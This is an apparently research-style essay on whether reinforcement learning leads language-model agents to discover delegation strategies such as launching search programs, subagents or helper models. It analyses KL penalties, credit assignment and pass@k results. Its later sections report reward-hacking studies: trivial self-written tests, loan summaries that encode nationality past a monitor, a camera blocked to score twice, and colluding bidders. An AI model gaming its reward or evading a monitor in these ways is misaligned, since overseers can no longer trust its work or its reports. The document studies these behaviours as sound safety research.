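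With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agents learned to write nothing. The student then wrote nothing either, and an empty reply scores a neutral 0.5. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. Most of the divergence came from the first few messages, because once a transcript contains several empty lines, Mixtral also predicts more of them, and continuing the pattern adds very little divergence. A budget of 10 nats was too small for the agents to change the spacing or make silence certain, but they still used almost all of it to make silence more likely.

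Ten nats correspond to a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real teaching conversations would have a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agents had probably moved further from people than from Mixtral. GPT-3.5 compared pairs of transcripts and judged the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7 percent of pairs and more complex or unpredictable in 71 percent. Against the 20-nat agents, the figures were 88.7 and 96 percent. When the conversations were twice as long with the same budget, silence was about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20. A budget that looks tight per token can therefore allow a complete change of behavior over a long episode.

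The training runs are also evidence about which strategies training can discover. Each run had at least 6 million one-token steps, or at least 23,000 conversations. A divergence of 20 nats implies only that Mixtral produces such silent conversations at least once in about 500 million attempts. If the true frequency is close to that minimum, no run sampled a silent conversation from the untrained model, and training must have built the strategy from single empty messages. This is plausible because each empty message is rewarded within a few tokens and makes the next one more likely. A half-written search script gets no reward, so the runs are weaker evidence that training would find delegation.

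Cohen and colleagues trained three agents with a KL budget of 20 nats and four with a budget of 10. One of the four earned much less reward than the others, and they discarded it as insufficiently optimized. That was reasonable because they were studying what a well-optimized agent does. But the discarded run is also evidence about whether training discovers the strategy. With the same reward, reference policy and budget, training found the strategy in three runs and largely missed it in the fourth. Four runs are too few to estimate a failure rate.

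They had first tried a fixed penalty per token, as is usual in industry, but could not find a strength that worked. With a weak penalty, the agent eventually found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty. With a penalty strong enough to prevent this, the agent never started to learn. The Δ/β shift in log-odds at the regularized optimum may explain why. If an early improvement adds 0.1 to the reward and the final strategy adds 5, then at β = 0.1 the early improvement shifts the log-odds by 1 nat, which is enough to build on, but the final strategy shifts them by 50. At β = 1, the final shift falls to 5 nats and the early one to 0.1, so the agent's behavior barely changes at the start. A budget avoids the problem because it works like a penalty whose strength adjusts as the available reward grows.

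### Which policy the penalty refers to

A KL penalty toward a fixed reference applies for as long as the behavior lasts. If a policy always makes the launch that has a 1-in-22,000 chance under the reference, every rollout has 10 nats of divergence for the rest of training.

Moonshot AI's report *Kimi K2.5* (2026), on a model that the company also trained to launch subagents, describes a penalty with a moving reference. For each token, training subtracts

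τ · (log(π/π_old))²

where τ sets the strength and π_old is the policy that generated the current batch of rollouts. For small changes, the average of the squared term is about twice the KL divergence between the two policies. When the next batch arrives, π_old is the newer policy and the penalty starts again from zero. Suppose that 100 updates each raise the log-probability of a launch by 0.1. The total rise is again 10 nats, but the penalties on the launch add up to only τ, compared with 100τ for a single jump of the same size. After that, nothing pulls the policy back.

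With a fixed reference policy, an agent that does a long task itself keeps incurring KL divergence, which it can avoid by delegating. With a moving reference, there is no lasting penalty to avoid, so delegation is favored only if it yields more task reward than direct work. If it does, the penalty slows the spread of delegation but doesn't limit how common it becomes.

Some recipes lie in between. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs where scores on programming problems suddenly dropped, or progress stalled while the divergence spiked. The researchers responded by resetting the reference to a newer policy and restarting the optimizer. Like the resets that Huang and colleagues analyzed, resetting the reference removes the original reference's limit on total drift.

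Even a frozen reference may already be far from the model that came out of pretraining. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains models to review scientific papers, uses a reference that has already been through a first stage of expert training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) goes further by training separate specialist models with reinforcement learning in areas such as programming and search, using them to generate training data for a general model, and then applying reinforcement learning to that model. If the reference in this last stage is the model at the start of the stage, as is common, a strategy that a specialist discovered is already ordinary behavior for the reference and carries little or no penalty.

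A moving reference can also help a policy learn from rare rewards. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) used GRPO as a comparison method, training small models from scratch with a penalty toward the policy that had generated each batch. Without that penalty, error rose during training when reward came only at the end of an episode. The penalty stopped the policy from moving too far from the one that generated its data while training reused each batch for several updates.

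### Which recipes keep the penalty

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that all cutting-edge language models had a KL penalty toward a purely predictive base policy. Published recipes soon began to omit it. *DAPO*, an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the penalty in March 2025 on the grounds that a model learning to produce long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it started, so the restriction is unnecessary. It also replaced the learned reward model, whose errors a policy can exploit, with a direct check of the final answer. *DAPO*'s list of measured improvements doesn't include removing the penalty, so the size of that effect is unknown.

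*UloRL* (2025), a recipe for training models to produce very long outputs, followed DAPO in removing the penalty. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to mix reasoning with tool calls, sets the penalty's coefficient to zero. ReviewGuard keeps a coefficient of 0.1. DeepSeek-V3.2 keeps the penalty but varies its strength by subject, and reports that performance on mathematics can improve with a weak penalty or none. These recipes show no steady trend toward dropping the penalty, and they may not represent what the largest companies do, since those companies publish few such details.

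The KL penalty used in training can act differently from the one in the formula. For each sampled token, GRPO usually computes the ratio ρ = π_ref/π and penalizes ρ − log ρ − 1, whose average is the KL divergence. But training follows the gradient of this estimate, which can differ from the gradient of the exact divergence. *iGRPO* (2026), which keeps such a penalty, shows that its gradient pushes down a sampled token's log-probability with weight β(1 − ρ). If the policy makes a token a million times more likely than the reference does, ρ is nearly zero and the weight is nearly β, whereas the exact divergence would give a weight of β · log(1/ρ), or about 14β.

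For delegation this matters a great deal. In the two-option model, the usual estimate changes the equation to

dℓ/dt = Δ · p(1 − p) − β(p − p0)

With p0 = 10^-4, Δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the policy now settles at about 80 percent delegation, while the exact penalty would hold it at 1.5 percent. A strategy's rarity under the reference policy now has almost no effect on where training ends up. It still determines how long training takes to sample the strategy, so training still won't find one with p0 = 10^-9.

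DeepSeek-V3.2 corrects the estimate by multiplying it by the ratio of the token's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that generated the data. This restores the exact gradient for each token. DeepSeek made the change to address the opposite extreme, where a sampled token is far less likely under the current policy than under the reference. The uncorrected estimate gives such a token a very large weight, and the resulting noise degrades later outputs.

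Even after this correction, these recipes differ from the theoretical objective in a second way, because the gradient for each token contains only the divergence at that token. Suppose that launching a process avoids 90 nats of divergence later in the rollout. The launch gets credit for that saving in the theoretical objective but not in these recipes, where the later penalties adjust only the later tokens. It would get the credit if designers subtracted the penalty from the reward itself. Even without that change, the penalty can favor delegation indirectly by keeping direct work close to the reference, which may keep direct work's score low and so increase the reward advantage of delegating.

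### Other limits on rare strategies

Recipes without a KL penalty still limit how quickly a policy can change. The most common method is clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a set multiple of what it was when the batch was sampled. DAPO notes that with the usual setting of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one round, while a token at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. DAPO raised the upper setting to 0.28 because the tighter limit was suppressing exploration.

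This is a modest delay for a strategy that depends on one rare token. If every round contains a successful example, raising the token's probability from 10^-4 to one half takes about 47 rounds at the usual setting and 35 at DAPO's. The setting makes no difference if there are no successful examples.

The way a system samples its rollouts can matter more. DeepSeek-V3.2 uses top-p sampling during training, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability. If that total is 0.95, top-p sampling will almost always drop a token of probability 10^-4. When that happens, a launch that depends on the token has no chance of being tried, however many rollouts the run contains. A launch that requires 13 choices, each with a probability of one half, is about as rare, but top-p sampling keeps all the tokens it needs.

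Designers also filter the tasks. For one group of synthetic agent tasks, DeepSeek kept only the 4,417 that the model solved at least once in 100 attempts. If a task can only be solved by a delegation strategy that the model uses with probability 10^-4 per attempt, it has about a 1 percent chance of passing this filter. The filter saves computing power, but it also removes many of the tasks on which delegation would help most.

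### Does training go beyond the base model?

Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Most of them measure this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and pass@k at large k approximates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

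*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested base models and their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when allowed only a few attempts at each, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In one training run, the share of training problems solved in a single attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

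Because a model can guess a numerical answer if it has enough attempts, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in one set of school mathematics questions. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it answered, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

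Most of their controlled runs had no KL penalty, so the penalty cannot be the main reason for the narrowing. Adding one with a coefficient of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower than in the run without it. This drop is surprising, since one would expect a pull toward the base model to preserve its range of solutions. They ran only one such test, at one strength, and the cause of the drop is unclear.

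The main counterexample was ProRL, a prolonged-training recipe that keeps a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers argued that long training expands what a model can solve, especially where the base model had little practice. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), four of whom also co-wrote the ProRL paper, tested this claim on individual questions in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave the base and trained models the same number of attempts, up to 8,192 on mathematics problems and 16,384 on some puzzles, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once.

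| Trained model | Both solve | Only trained solves | Only base solves | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL made real gains on a few kinds of puzzle, and an earlier version stayed ahead of its base model on three of them at every number of attempts tested. Much more often, training made the model more reliable on questions the base model could already solve occasionally. On a hard graph-coloring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12 to 96 percent, but the base model also solved every question when given 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, training raised single-attempt accuracy from 4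 to 28 percent, but with 1,024 attempts the base model reached 40 percent and the trained model only 30.

The losses grew with training. On a set of olympiad problems, one run had gained 13 questions and lost 22 by step 30, and had gained 5 and lost 61 by step 300. Supervised training on the same data did better in this respect. On Minerva, a model trained on worked solutions solved 66.9 percent of questions in 256 attempts, compared with 55.2 percent for a model trained by reinforcement learning, although the reinforcement learning model solved more with a single attempt.

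"Unsolved" in these tests means unsolved within a certain number of attempts. If a base model fails all 8,192 attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 2,700. A strategy with a probability of 10^-4 would go unseen in 8,192 attempts about 44 percent of the time, but a training run of a million rollouts would sample it about 100 times. Some abilities that seem new may therefore have been present in the base model at a low probability, which training can amplify.

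Work from 2026 has narrowed the disagreement. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses theory and experiments to argue that training makes the model better at small steps it can already do, which lets it produce long solutions that the base model did not. If the base model gets each step of a ten-step problem right 30 percent of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts. If training raises each step to 90 percent, the model solves it 35 percent of the time. This can accurately be described as either sharpening old skills or gaining a new one.

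*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base* (2026) accepts that a model cannot learn from a problem through ordinary training if every attempt fails. It argues that the model first needs some outside structure, which an ordered sequence of tasks can provide. The graph-search experiment by Prakash and Buvanesh, in which easier graphs made the hard ones learnable, is a clear example. Both camps now largely agree that training amplifies what the model already samples, and that it goes beyond this only when easier tasks, simpler steps or demonstrations make the solution likely enough to be sampled.

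For delegation, these results suggest that training could readily amplify a launch that the base model already makes in one attempt in a hundred. A launch that is much rarer than a working direct method is more likely to be lost, as some of the questions were. But almost all of this evidence comes from problems that a model answers in a single response. Yue and colleagues suggest that interacting with an environment over many turns might produce experience that single answers do not. An agent can read an error message and repair its script, so the success rate of its first try may understate what it can achieve.

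### Staying close without a penalty

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning stays fairly close to its starting point even without a KL penalty. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and a larger model on a robot task, with a pass-or-fail reward and no KL term. Reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' earlier abilities than supervised training that reached similar scores.

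To find out why, they compared four training methods on the science questions. Two learned from the model's own samples and two from outside examples, and in each pair only one method also learned from failures. Both methods that used the model's own samples stayed closer to the base model, so the sampling, not the use of failures, was responsible. Divergence from the base model explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification task and 71 percent in the language models. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between divergence and forgetting.

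Shenfeld and colleagues also prove that, under simplifying assumptions, policy-gradient training with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy among those that always succeed. This policy keeps the starting policy's successful rollouts in their original proportions and drops the failures. The KL-regularized optimum approaches the same policy as β shrinks to zero.

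Whether this tendency works against delegation depends on where the successes come from. Take again a model that delegates in 1 of 1,000 attempts and succeeds in half of those, while its other attempts succeed once in 10,000. Always succeeding by delegation requires a divergence of 7.6 nats, compared with 9.2 for always succeeding directly. Delegation is closer because the divergence does not count the work of the launched process. The nearest policy that always succeeds therefore delegates five sixths of the time. If direct attempts instead succeed 10 percent of the time, that policy delegates in only about 0.5 percent of rollouts.

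The theorem assumes that each update fully fits the successful samples, but real runs take small gradient steps. With small steps, the more common of two successful strategies gains faster, as in the earlier three-option example. If delegation starts as a small share of the successes, that share will tend to shrink, even if delegation works every time. Delegation will tend to displace the direct method if it starts as the main source of success, with or without a KL penalty.

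## How delayed and sparse reward reaches the decision to delegate

Suppose an agent launches a search program during a training rollout, and the rollout earns a high reward. Delegation becomes more common only if the update raises the probability of the tokens that launched the program. One obstacle is delay, since the reward may come thousands of tokens after the launch. Reward may also be sparse, with most launches earning nothing because the script crashes or the task is too hard. It is noisy as well, because it depends on many other choices, which can make the launch's own contribution hard to detect. The benefit may also come only after the rollout has ended, as when an agent trains a model that helps with later tasks.

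Reward delay within a rollout does little harm by itself, but ordinary training can learn almost nothing from reward that arrives after the rollout ends.

### One score for every token

When reward comes only at the end, REINFORCE and GRPO give every token of the rollout the same credit. Each rollout contributes

(R − b) · Σ_t ∇log π(a_t | h_t)

to the gradient, where R is the final reward, b a baseline such as the group's mean reward, a_t the token at position t and h_t everything before it. The factor R − b does not depend on t. A launch at token 100 of a 20,000-token rollout therefore gets exactly as much credit as the last token, and the average over many rollouts is the correct gradient. If launching raises the expected final reward by Δ, the push toward launching is proportional to Δ, whether the reward comes ten tokens later or ten thousand.

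Discounting changes this. With a discount factor γ, a reward k steps away counts only γ^k as much. At γ = 0.99, a reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7 percent of its weight, and one 2,000 steps away keeps about two parts in a billion. It matters what counts as a step. Five hundred tokens is about a page of text, so discounting per token would wipe out the credit for most launches, but a rollout of 30 turns (a turn being one command and its output) keeps 74 percent when the discount applies per turn. Language-model training mostly avoids the issue, because a discount of 1.0 is common practice, according to Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*

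Delay does add variance. Everything the agent does after the launch also affects R, and the update credits the launch with all of it. *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha et al., 2026) gives an example from a simulated science laboratory. Two rollouts both end with a reward of 0.4. In one, the agent failed to gather the items for its experiment, and in the other, it gathered the right items but misread the results. GRPO gives both the same advantage, so if 0.4 is below the group's average, the second rollout makes correct gathering less likely. In the same way, an agent that launches an excellent search and then garbles the answer becomes less likely to launch one. Such errors cancel out over many rollouts, but a rare strategy appears in only a few.

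The original GRPO formula divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens, so tokens in shorter rollouts get more weight. If delegating takes 2,000 tokens and direct work takes 20,000, each token of a delegating rollout gets ten times the weight for the same advantage. Delegation therefore spreads faster if it works and declines faster if it doesn't.

### What a learned value function changes

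Some algorithms, notably proximal policy optimization (PPO), also train a value function V, a second network that predicts the final reward from what has happened so far. The credit for a token is then a weighted sum of later changes in the prediction:

A_t = Σ_l λ^l · [r_(t+l) + V(s_(t+l+1)) − V(s_(t+l))]

where s_t is the state at token t, r_t the reward received there, and λ a setting between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the sum collapses to R − V(s_t), which is the credit from before with a better baseline. At lower settings, a token's credit depends mostly on how the prediction changes soon after it.

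When V is accurate, this removes the delay. If V predicts 0.5 before a launch and 0.9 after it, the launch gets about 0.4 of credit at once, largely free of noise from later tokens. But V has to learn that launches help, and it learns from the same rollouts as the policy. If delegation occurs once in 10,000 rollouts, V has almost no examples of it and will probably predict 0.5 both before and after the launch. The gap between the final reward and V's prediction then appears only at the end, and at the usual λ = 0.95 a launch 500 tokens earlier gets less than one part in 100 billion of it.

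Credit is easier to assign when a search program returns its result immediately, because V can often recognize a good result without having seen delegation before. The token that ran the program can then get the credit, and tokens that wrote the script 50 positions earlier get about 8 percent as much. If the program instead runs in the background and the agent checks on it much later, most of the credit goes to the command that checked.

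Yuan and colleagues found that this decay, together with a badly initialized value function, made PPO fail at long mathematical reasoning. People often initialize V from a reward model, which gives low scores to unfinished answers. V then rises as an answer nears completion, which inflates the credit for early tokens and makes the policy write shorter answers. The researchers first trained V on rollouts from a fixed policy, and they set λ to 1.0 when training V but kept a lower λ for the policy. Scores on competition mathematics problems rose from 5.6 to 49.0. *VAPO* (2025), a later training recipe, adopted both changes.

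When the λ used in the policy's update is below 1, the update includes the value function's predictions for later tokens, and errors in those predictions bias it. A value function that predicts too little reward after a search is launched would therefore slow the policy in learning to launch searches, however well they worked, until the value function had been trained on enough of them. Yuan and colleagues argue that training the value function with a different λ adds no bias to the policy's update, but this is true only of the prediction subtracted at the current token.

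### How many rollouts it takes to detect a benefit

Let p be the fraction of rollouts that delegate, Δ the advantage of delegating and σ² the variance of reward between attempts at the same task. After n rollouts, the accumulated push on the log-odds of delegation has an average proportional to n · p(1 − p) · Δ and a standard deviation proportional to σ · √(n · p(1 − p)). The average is z times the standard deviation when

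n = z² · σ² / (p(1 − p) · Δ²)

This is also the formula for detecting a difference between two group means. At z = 2, the chance that noise has pushed delegation in the wrong direction is about 2 percent.

If an agent passes a pass-or-fail task about half the time, σ² is 0.25. If delegating adds 0.1 to the success rate and occurs in 1 percent of rollouts, then n = 4 × 0.25 / (0.0099 × 0.01), or about 10,100 rollouts, of which 101 delegate. If delegation occurs in only 1 in 10,000 rollouts (p = 10^-4), n rises to a million, of which about 100 delegate.

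Published runs fall on both sides of these figures. Terzolo and colleagues' GRPO runs sampled between about 80,000 and 256,000 rollouts, enough to detect this advantage if the initial delegation rate is above roughly 0.12 percent in the smallest run and 0.04 percent in the largest. *Mosaic* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 tasks with eight rollouts each to train agents that could launch subagents. With 8,000 rollouts, the threshold is about 1.3 percent. The policy can change before a run passes a statistical test, but below the threshold, the direction of the change depends largely on chance.

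Delay increases the number of rollouts needed by shrinking Δ. If a launch raises the chance of completing one stage from 0.4 to 0.9, and the remaining stages always succeed, Δ is 0.5. If the agent completes the remaining stages only one time in five, Δ falls to 0.1, and the run needs 25 times as many rollouts for the same σ².

Sparsity by itself is less of a problem than noise. Suppose delegation occurs in 1 percent of rollouts and raises their success rate by only one percentage point. If direct work succeeds half the time, detecting the difference takes about a million rollouts. If direct work never succeeds, about one rollout in 10,000 earns a reward, and every rewarded rollout is one that delegated. Rare rewards are easy to learn from when only delegation produces them, provided the run is long enough to contain a few.

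### When early failures suppress a useful skill

The calculation so far treats Δ as fixed, but an agent usually delegates badly at first and improves with practice. If its early attempts do worse than direct work, training makes delegation rarer, so the agent has fewer chances to improve at it.

Whether the agent escapes depends on how quickly it learns. Suppose that direct work succeeds 50 percent of the time, and that delegation starts at 20 percent and improves steadily to 50 percent over K delegating attempts. The average shortfall over those attempts is 0.15, so the log-odds of delegating fall by 0.15 · K · η, where η is the learning rate per rollout. With 1,000 rollouts per update and a learning rate of 1, as in the earlier examples, η is 0.001.

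If K is 1,000, the log-odds of delegating fall by 0.15. Delegation drops from 1 percent of rollouts to 0.86 percent, and the agent gets the practice it needs within about 110,000 rollouts. If K is 40,000, the log-odds fall by 6 and delegation drops to about 1 in 40,000 rollouts. The agent would then need nearly 600 million rollouts to get enough practice, so a 40-fold increase in K makes the run about 5,000 times longer.

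The trap mainly affects tasks that the agent can already do without delegating. In a GRPO group where 15 direct attempts pass and one delegating attempt fails, the failed attempt gets an advantage of −3.9. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero, so the failed delegation isn't penalized.

A KL penalty limits how far training suppresses delegation while it is still worse than direct work. In the two-option model, with delegation 0.3 worse and β = 0.1, the exact penalty stops the decline once the log-odds of delegating have fallen by 3 nats, so a strategy that began at 1 percent settles near 0.05 percent. With the usual GRPO estimate of the penalty, it settles at about a quarter of its starting frequency. Recipes with no penalty have no such floor. The penalty can therefore keep delegation available until the agent gets better at it, perhaps through practice on other tasks.

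Experiments with tool use show a very similar trap. *Pixel Reasoner* (2025) describes a "learning trap" in which models that already reason fluently in text fail to develop their newer, weaker skill of operating on images. To counter this, it gives the model a bonus for attempting image operations when it uses them too seldom. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), an agent that got no reward for calling tools failed to learn to reason with them. Its early programs had missing imports, undefined variables and bad indentation, or did not print the result. *MENTOR* (2025) reports that small language models avoided tools when only the final outcome earned reward. Moonshot AI had a related problem, which it calls serial collapse, when training a model to launch subagents.

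An agent may also abandon a tool because the tool isn't worth using. *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found that tool use fell toward zero during ordinary training on visual tasks while accuracy improved. Adding a bonus raised tool use to 100 percent but improved performance only slightly.

One way to test whether a model rarely calls tools because it lacks skill is to reward practice with them and then remove that reward. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewarded tool skills in a first stage and only accuracy in a second. In the second stage, the model kept making three to five tool calls per question, compared with about one for a model trained on accuracy alone. If the calls had hurt accuracy, training should have removed them. It may not have had time to, but the result suggests that the accuracy-only model's low rate came partly from lack of skill.

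For delegation, the trap is probably mild when the agent writes a short search loop, which a modern coding model gets right most of the time. It should be much worse when the agent trains a new model, because the first few dozen attempts may all fail and the agent could have spent that time on direct work.

### An early action that makes a later one pay

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested directly whether reward can reinforce a preparatory action. They studied multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns undeserved reward through several steps, none of which is enough alone. Their remedy, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains each step only on its own reward and an overseer's judgment of whether the step looks useful for the future. In their two language-model environments, ordinary and myopic training received the same rewards and differed only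 in whether reward from the second step could reach the first.

In the test-driven development environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. An agent could therefore write correct but trivial tests and then trivial code to pass them.

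Under ordinary training, the agent learned in two stages to write tests that trivial code could pass. After 300 to 400 training steps the code had improved, but the tests were already narrower than those from myopic training. By about 500 steps the agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used a list already in order, and the code returned its input unchanged. Later the agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant. The myopic agent sorted the list. It earned less of the training reward but did better on hidden, high-quality tests. The same pattern appeared across ten runs of each method.

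The hack appeared during training under both methods, but only ordinary training reinforced it. Since the reward for easy tests came in the next step, this is good evidence that credit can reach an act whose only benefit is to make a later act score well, such as launching a search program.

The second environment required the two steps to share information. The agent summarized a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based on the summary alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 percent of the time. Without using nationality, an agent could earn an average reward of at most 0.4. Myopic training reached about that level, and ordinary training exceeded it. The ordinary agent had learned to describe English applicants,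 whose applications were labeled for rejection, more negatively than Welsh applicants with the same finances. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply.

The researchers gave the agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and compared the copy's decisions with the agent's own. Early in training the copy did nearly as well, so the agent was at first exploiting the way any reader responds to a negative summary. Its summaries and decisions adapted to each other only later. Writing these summaries earned reward from the start because the model already responded to them before training. A search script has the same advantage if the agent already knows what to do with a good result, but a newly trained model earns no reward until the agent has learned to use it.

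The third environment, Camera Dropbox, needs a longer sequence of actions. On a small grid, an agent is meant to push one box into a hole, after which a camera detects the box and ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push both boxes in and score twice. The agent earns 1 point per box and loses 0.01 per move. The researchers mostly computed the best policy for a given planning horizon instead of training one by trial and error, and longer horizons made blocking the camera more common. A neural network given ordinary training with PPO also learned to block the camera.

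*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the released data, the ordinary agents blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of cases, and the myopic agents never did. Heath also replaced the perfect overseer with learned ones. The best agent trained this way never hacked but did the intended task only 11.9 percent of the time. These were pilot runs of at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so they are weak evidence about whether a learned overseer would prevent hacking in a fully trained agent.

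An agent can also find a profitable strategy and fail to keep it. In an auction environment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each valued the item more in half of them. They could have won their auctions for a penny by taking turns. During ordinary training, the agents often tried to coordinate, sometimes by encoding their limits in the opening bid, and their rewards jumped when they did, but they always drifted back to competitive bidding. The researchers attribute this to the training setup, which had two learning agents and much longer episodes.

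The successes came under favorable conditions. In the two language-model environments, the reward was one step away and the untrained model already wrote somewhat narrow tests, so training did not have to discover rare behavior. The researchers also told the model that it was a bad programmer, to leave room for improvement, and they think this affected what it explored. In early versions of the environment, the model had very little tendency to hack, and ordinary training also produced honest policies.

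Myopic training would not block every form of delegation. A step ends when the agent receives a reward or a reply from its environment. If one command starts a search and a second submits its result, the first command gets no credit from the final score unless the overseer approves of it. If a single command does both, the search and the reward fall in the same step, so myopic training offers no protection.

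### Splitting the credit within a rollout

Assigning credit more precisely should help agents learn long tasks. Terzolo and colleagues divide each task into named subtasks, such as planning a route and spotting hazards. After each rollout, the policy grades itself on every subtask from 1 to 5 and identifies the turn that decided the outcome. Training divides the reward among the subtasks according to the grades, compares each share with the group's average for that subtask, and concentrates the resulting credit around the decisive turn. The grades only divide the reward, so the policy cannot increase its total reward by grading itself generously.

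They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on four tasks. Their method scored 11.5 points higher than GRPO on ScienceWorld, the science laboratory, where rollouts average 38 turns, and 9.8 points higher on a grid-navigation task. It made no clear difference on two research tasks with shorter rollouts. The method also lets the agent retry some failed rollouts and trains on its successful corrections, so better credit assignment may account for only part of the gains. The confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs.

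If the policy names a launch as the decisive turn, the effect on delegation could be large. In a 33-turn rollout with turns of equal length, the decisive turn's tokens get about 13 times the weight they would get if training spread that subtask's credit evenly. But this only happens if the policy recognizes that the launch was decisive and the designers chose a subtask that includes it.

Xu and colleagues work with agents that do launch subagents. The usual method gives every session, whether the main agent's or a subagent's, the same credit for the final result. Their method also scores each session separately by how much it raised the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A launch can then receive credit as soon as the subagent returns its result.

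On BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 difficult web-research questions, this raised accuracy from 35.3 to 38.9 percent for agents that periodically summarize their own history. For agents with subagents, accuracy rose only from 31.4 to 32.5 percent, which is within sampling error for a test of that size. The researchers suggest that subagents are harder because one subagent's result can influence several later sessions, so its immediate effect is a poor measure of its final contribution. The method also needs a known correct answer, and many tasks where search would help most, such as making a program faster, don't have one.

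### Rewards that arrive after the rollout ends

Suppose an agent spends a whole rollout training a helper model and fails its assigned task, which it would otherwise have passed half the time. In each of the next 100 rollouts, the helper raises the reward by 0.4. The agent has given up an expected reward of 0.5 and gained 40, but an ordinary policy gradient makes training a helper less likely, because the sum of rewards that multiplies ∇log π for that decision includes only rewards from the same rollout. The later rewards reinforce whatever the agent did in the later rollouts. If every attempt in a later group benefits equally, the group's mean rises by the same amount, and subtracting it removes even that credit.

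Designers can move this boundary by letting one rollout cover many tasks. An algorithm can also treat a time limit as a pause and add the value function's estimate of future reward, but that estimate must include the helper's benefit. Without one of these changes, training on the policy gradient alone never credits the investment, however large its return.

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows that other parts of a training system can reinforce giving up reward now for more later. In the paper's terms, an incentive is present if a behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner nevertheless acts as though it were absent. The paper tests for hidden incentives with a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next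 one by 1, so it increases total reward in the long run. The agent was trained using REINFORCE with a discount of zero, which counts only the current reward, and it almost always learned to defect, as intended.

The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Each learner's own update still ignored future rewards, but the agents now often learned to cooperate, especially in large populations with frequent replacement. Cooperators tended to collect the benefits of their own past moves, so they scored higher and population-based training copied them. When the researchers kept moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another, cooperation mostly disappeared. In a simulated news-recommendation system, population-based training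 made recommendations more accurate but also changed users' interests faster, and moving the learners between environments did not prevent this.

Cooperation sometimes emerged without an outer selection process. With a discount of zero, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three of five runs. An agent that is cooperating now was probably cooperating a moment ago, so cooperation coincides with high reward, and the algorithm wrongly attributes that reward to the current move. Delegation could be reinforced in a similar way if agents that build helpers keep working in the same environment and benefit from them.

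These experiments show that credit can cross the boundary, but not that training would discover a rare strategy as a result. Each policy in the prisoner's dilemma had a single parameter, initialized at random, so many learners cooperated often from the start. Selection also provides little information, since keeping the best of 20 models favors a trait by at most log 20, or about 3 nats, per round. A company that trains several candidate models and keeps the best could in principle select for agents that leave useful helpers behind, but only if the candidates already differed in how often they did so and each helper benefited the candidate that built it.

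## Finding the strategy by reasoning instead of by chance

The calculations so far assume that the agent delegates at random with probability p0. A language model that reasons before it acts may instead delegate on purpose. It was pretrained on text about search programs and solvers that shows delegation works, so when a task needs 2,000 careful decisions, it can infer that a search would help and launch one. If so, random exploration is the wrong way to model an agent that can plan, because the agent could delegate in its first rollout, before training has rewarded delegation.

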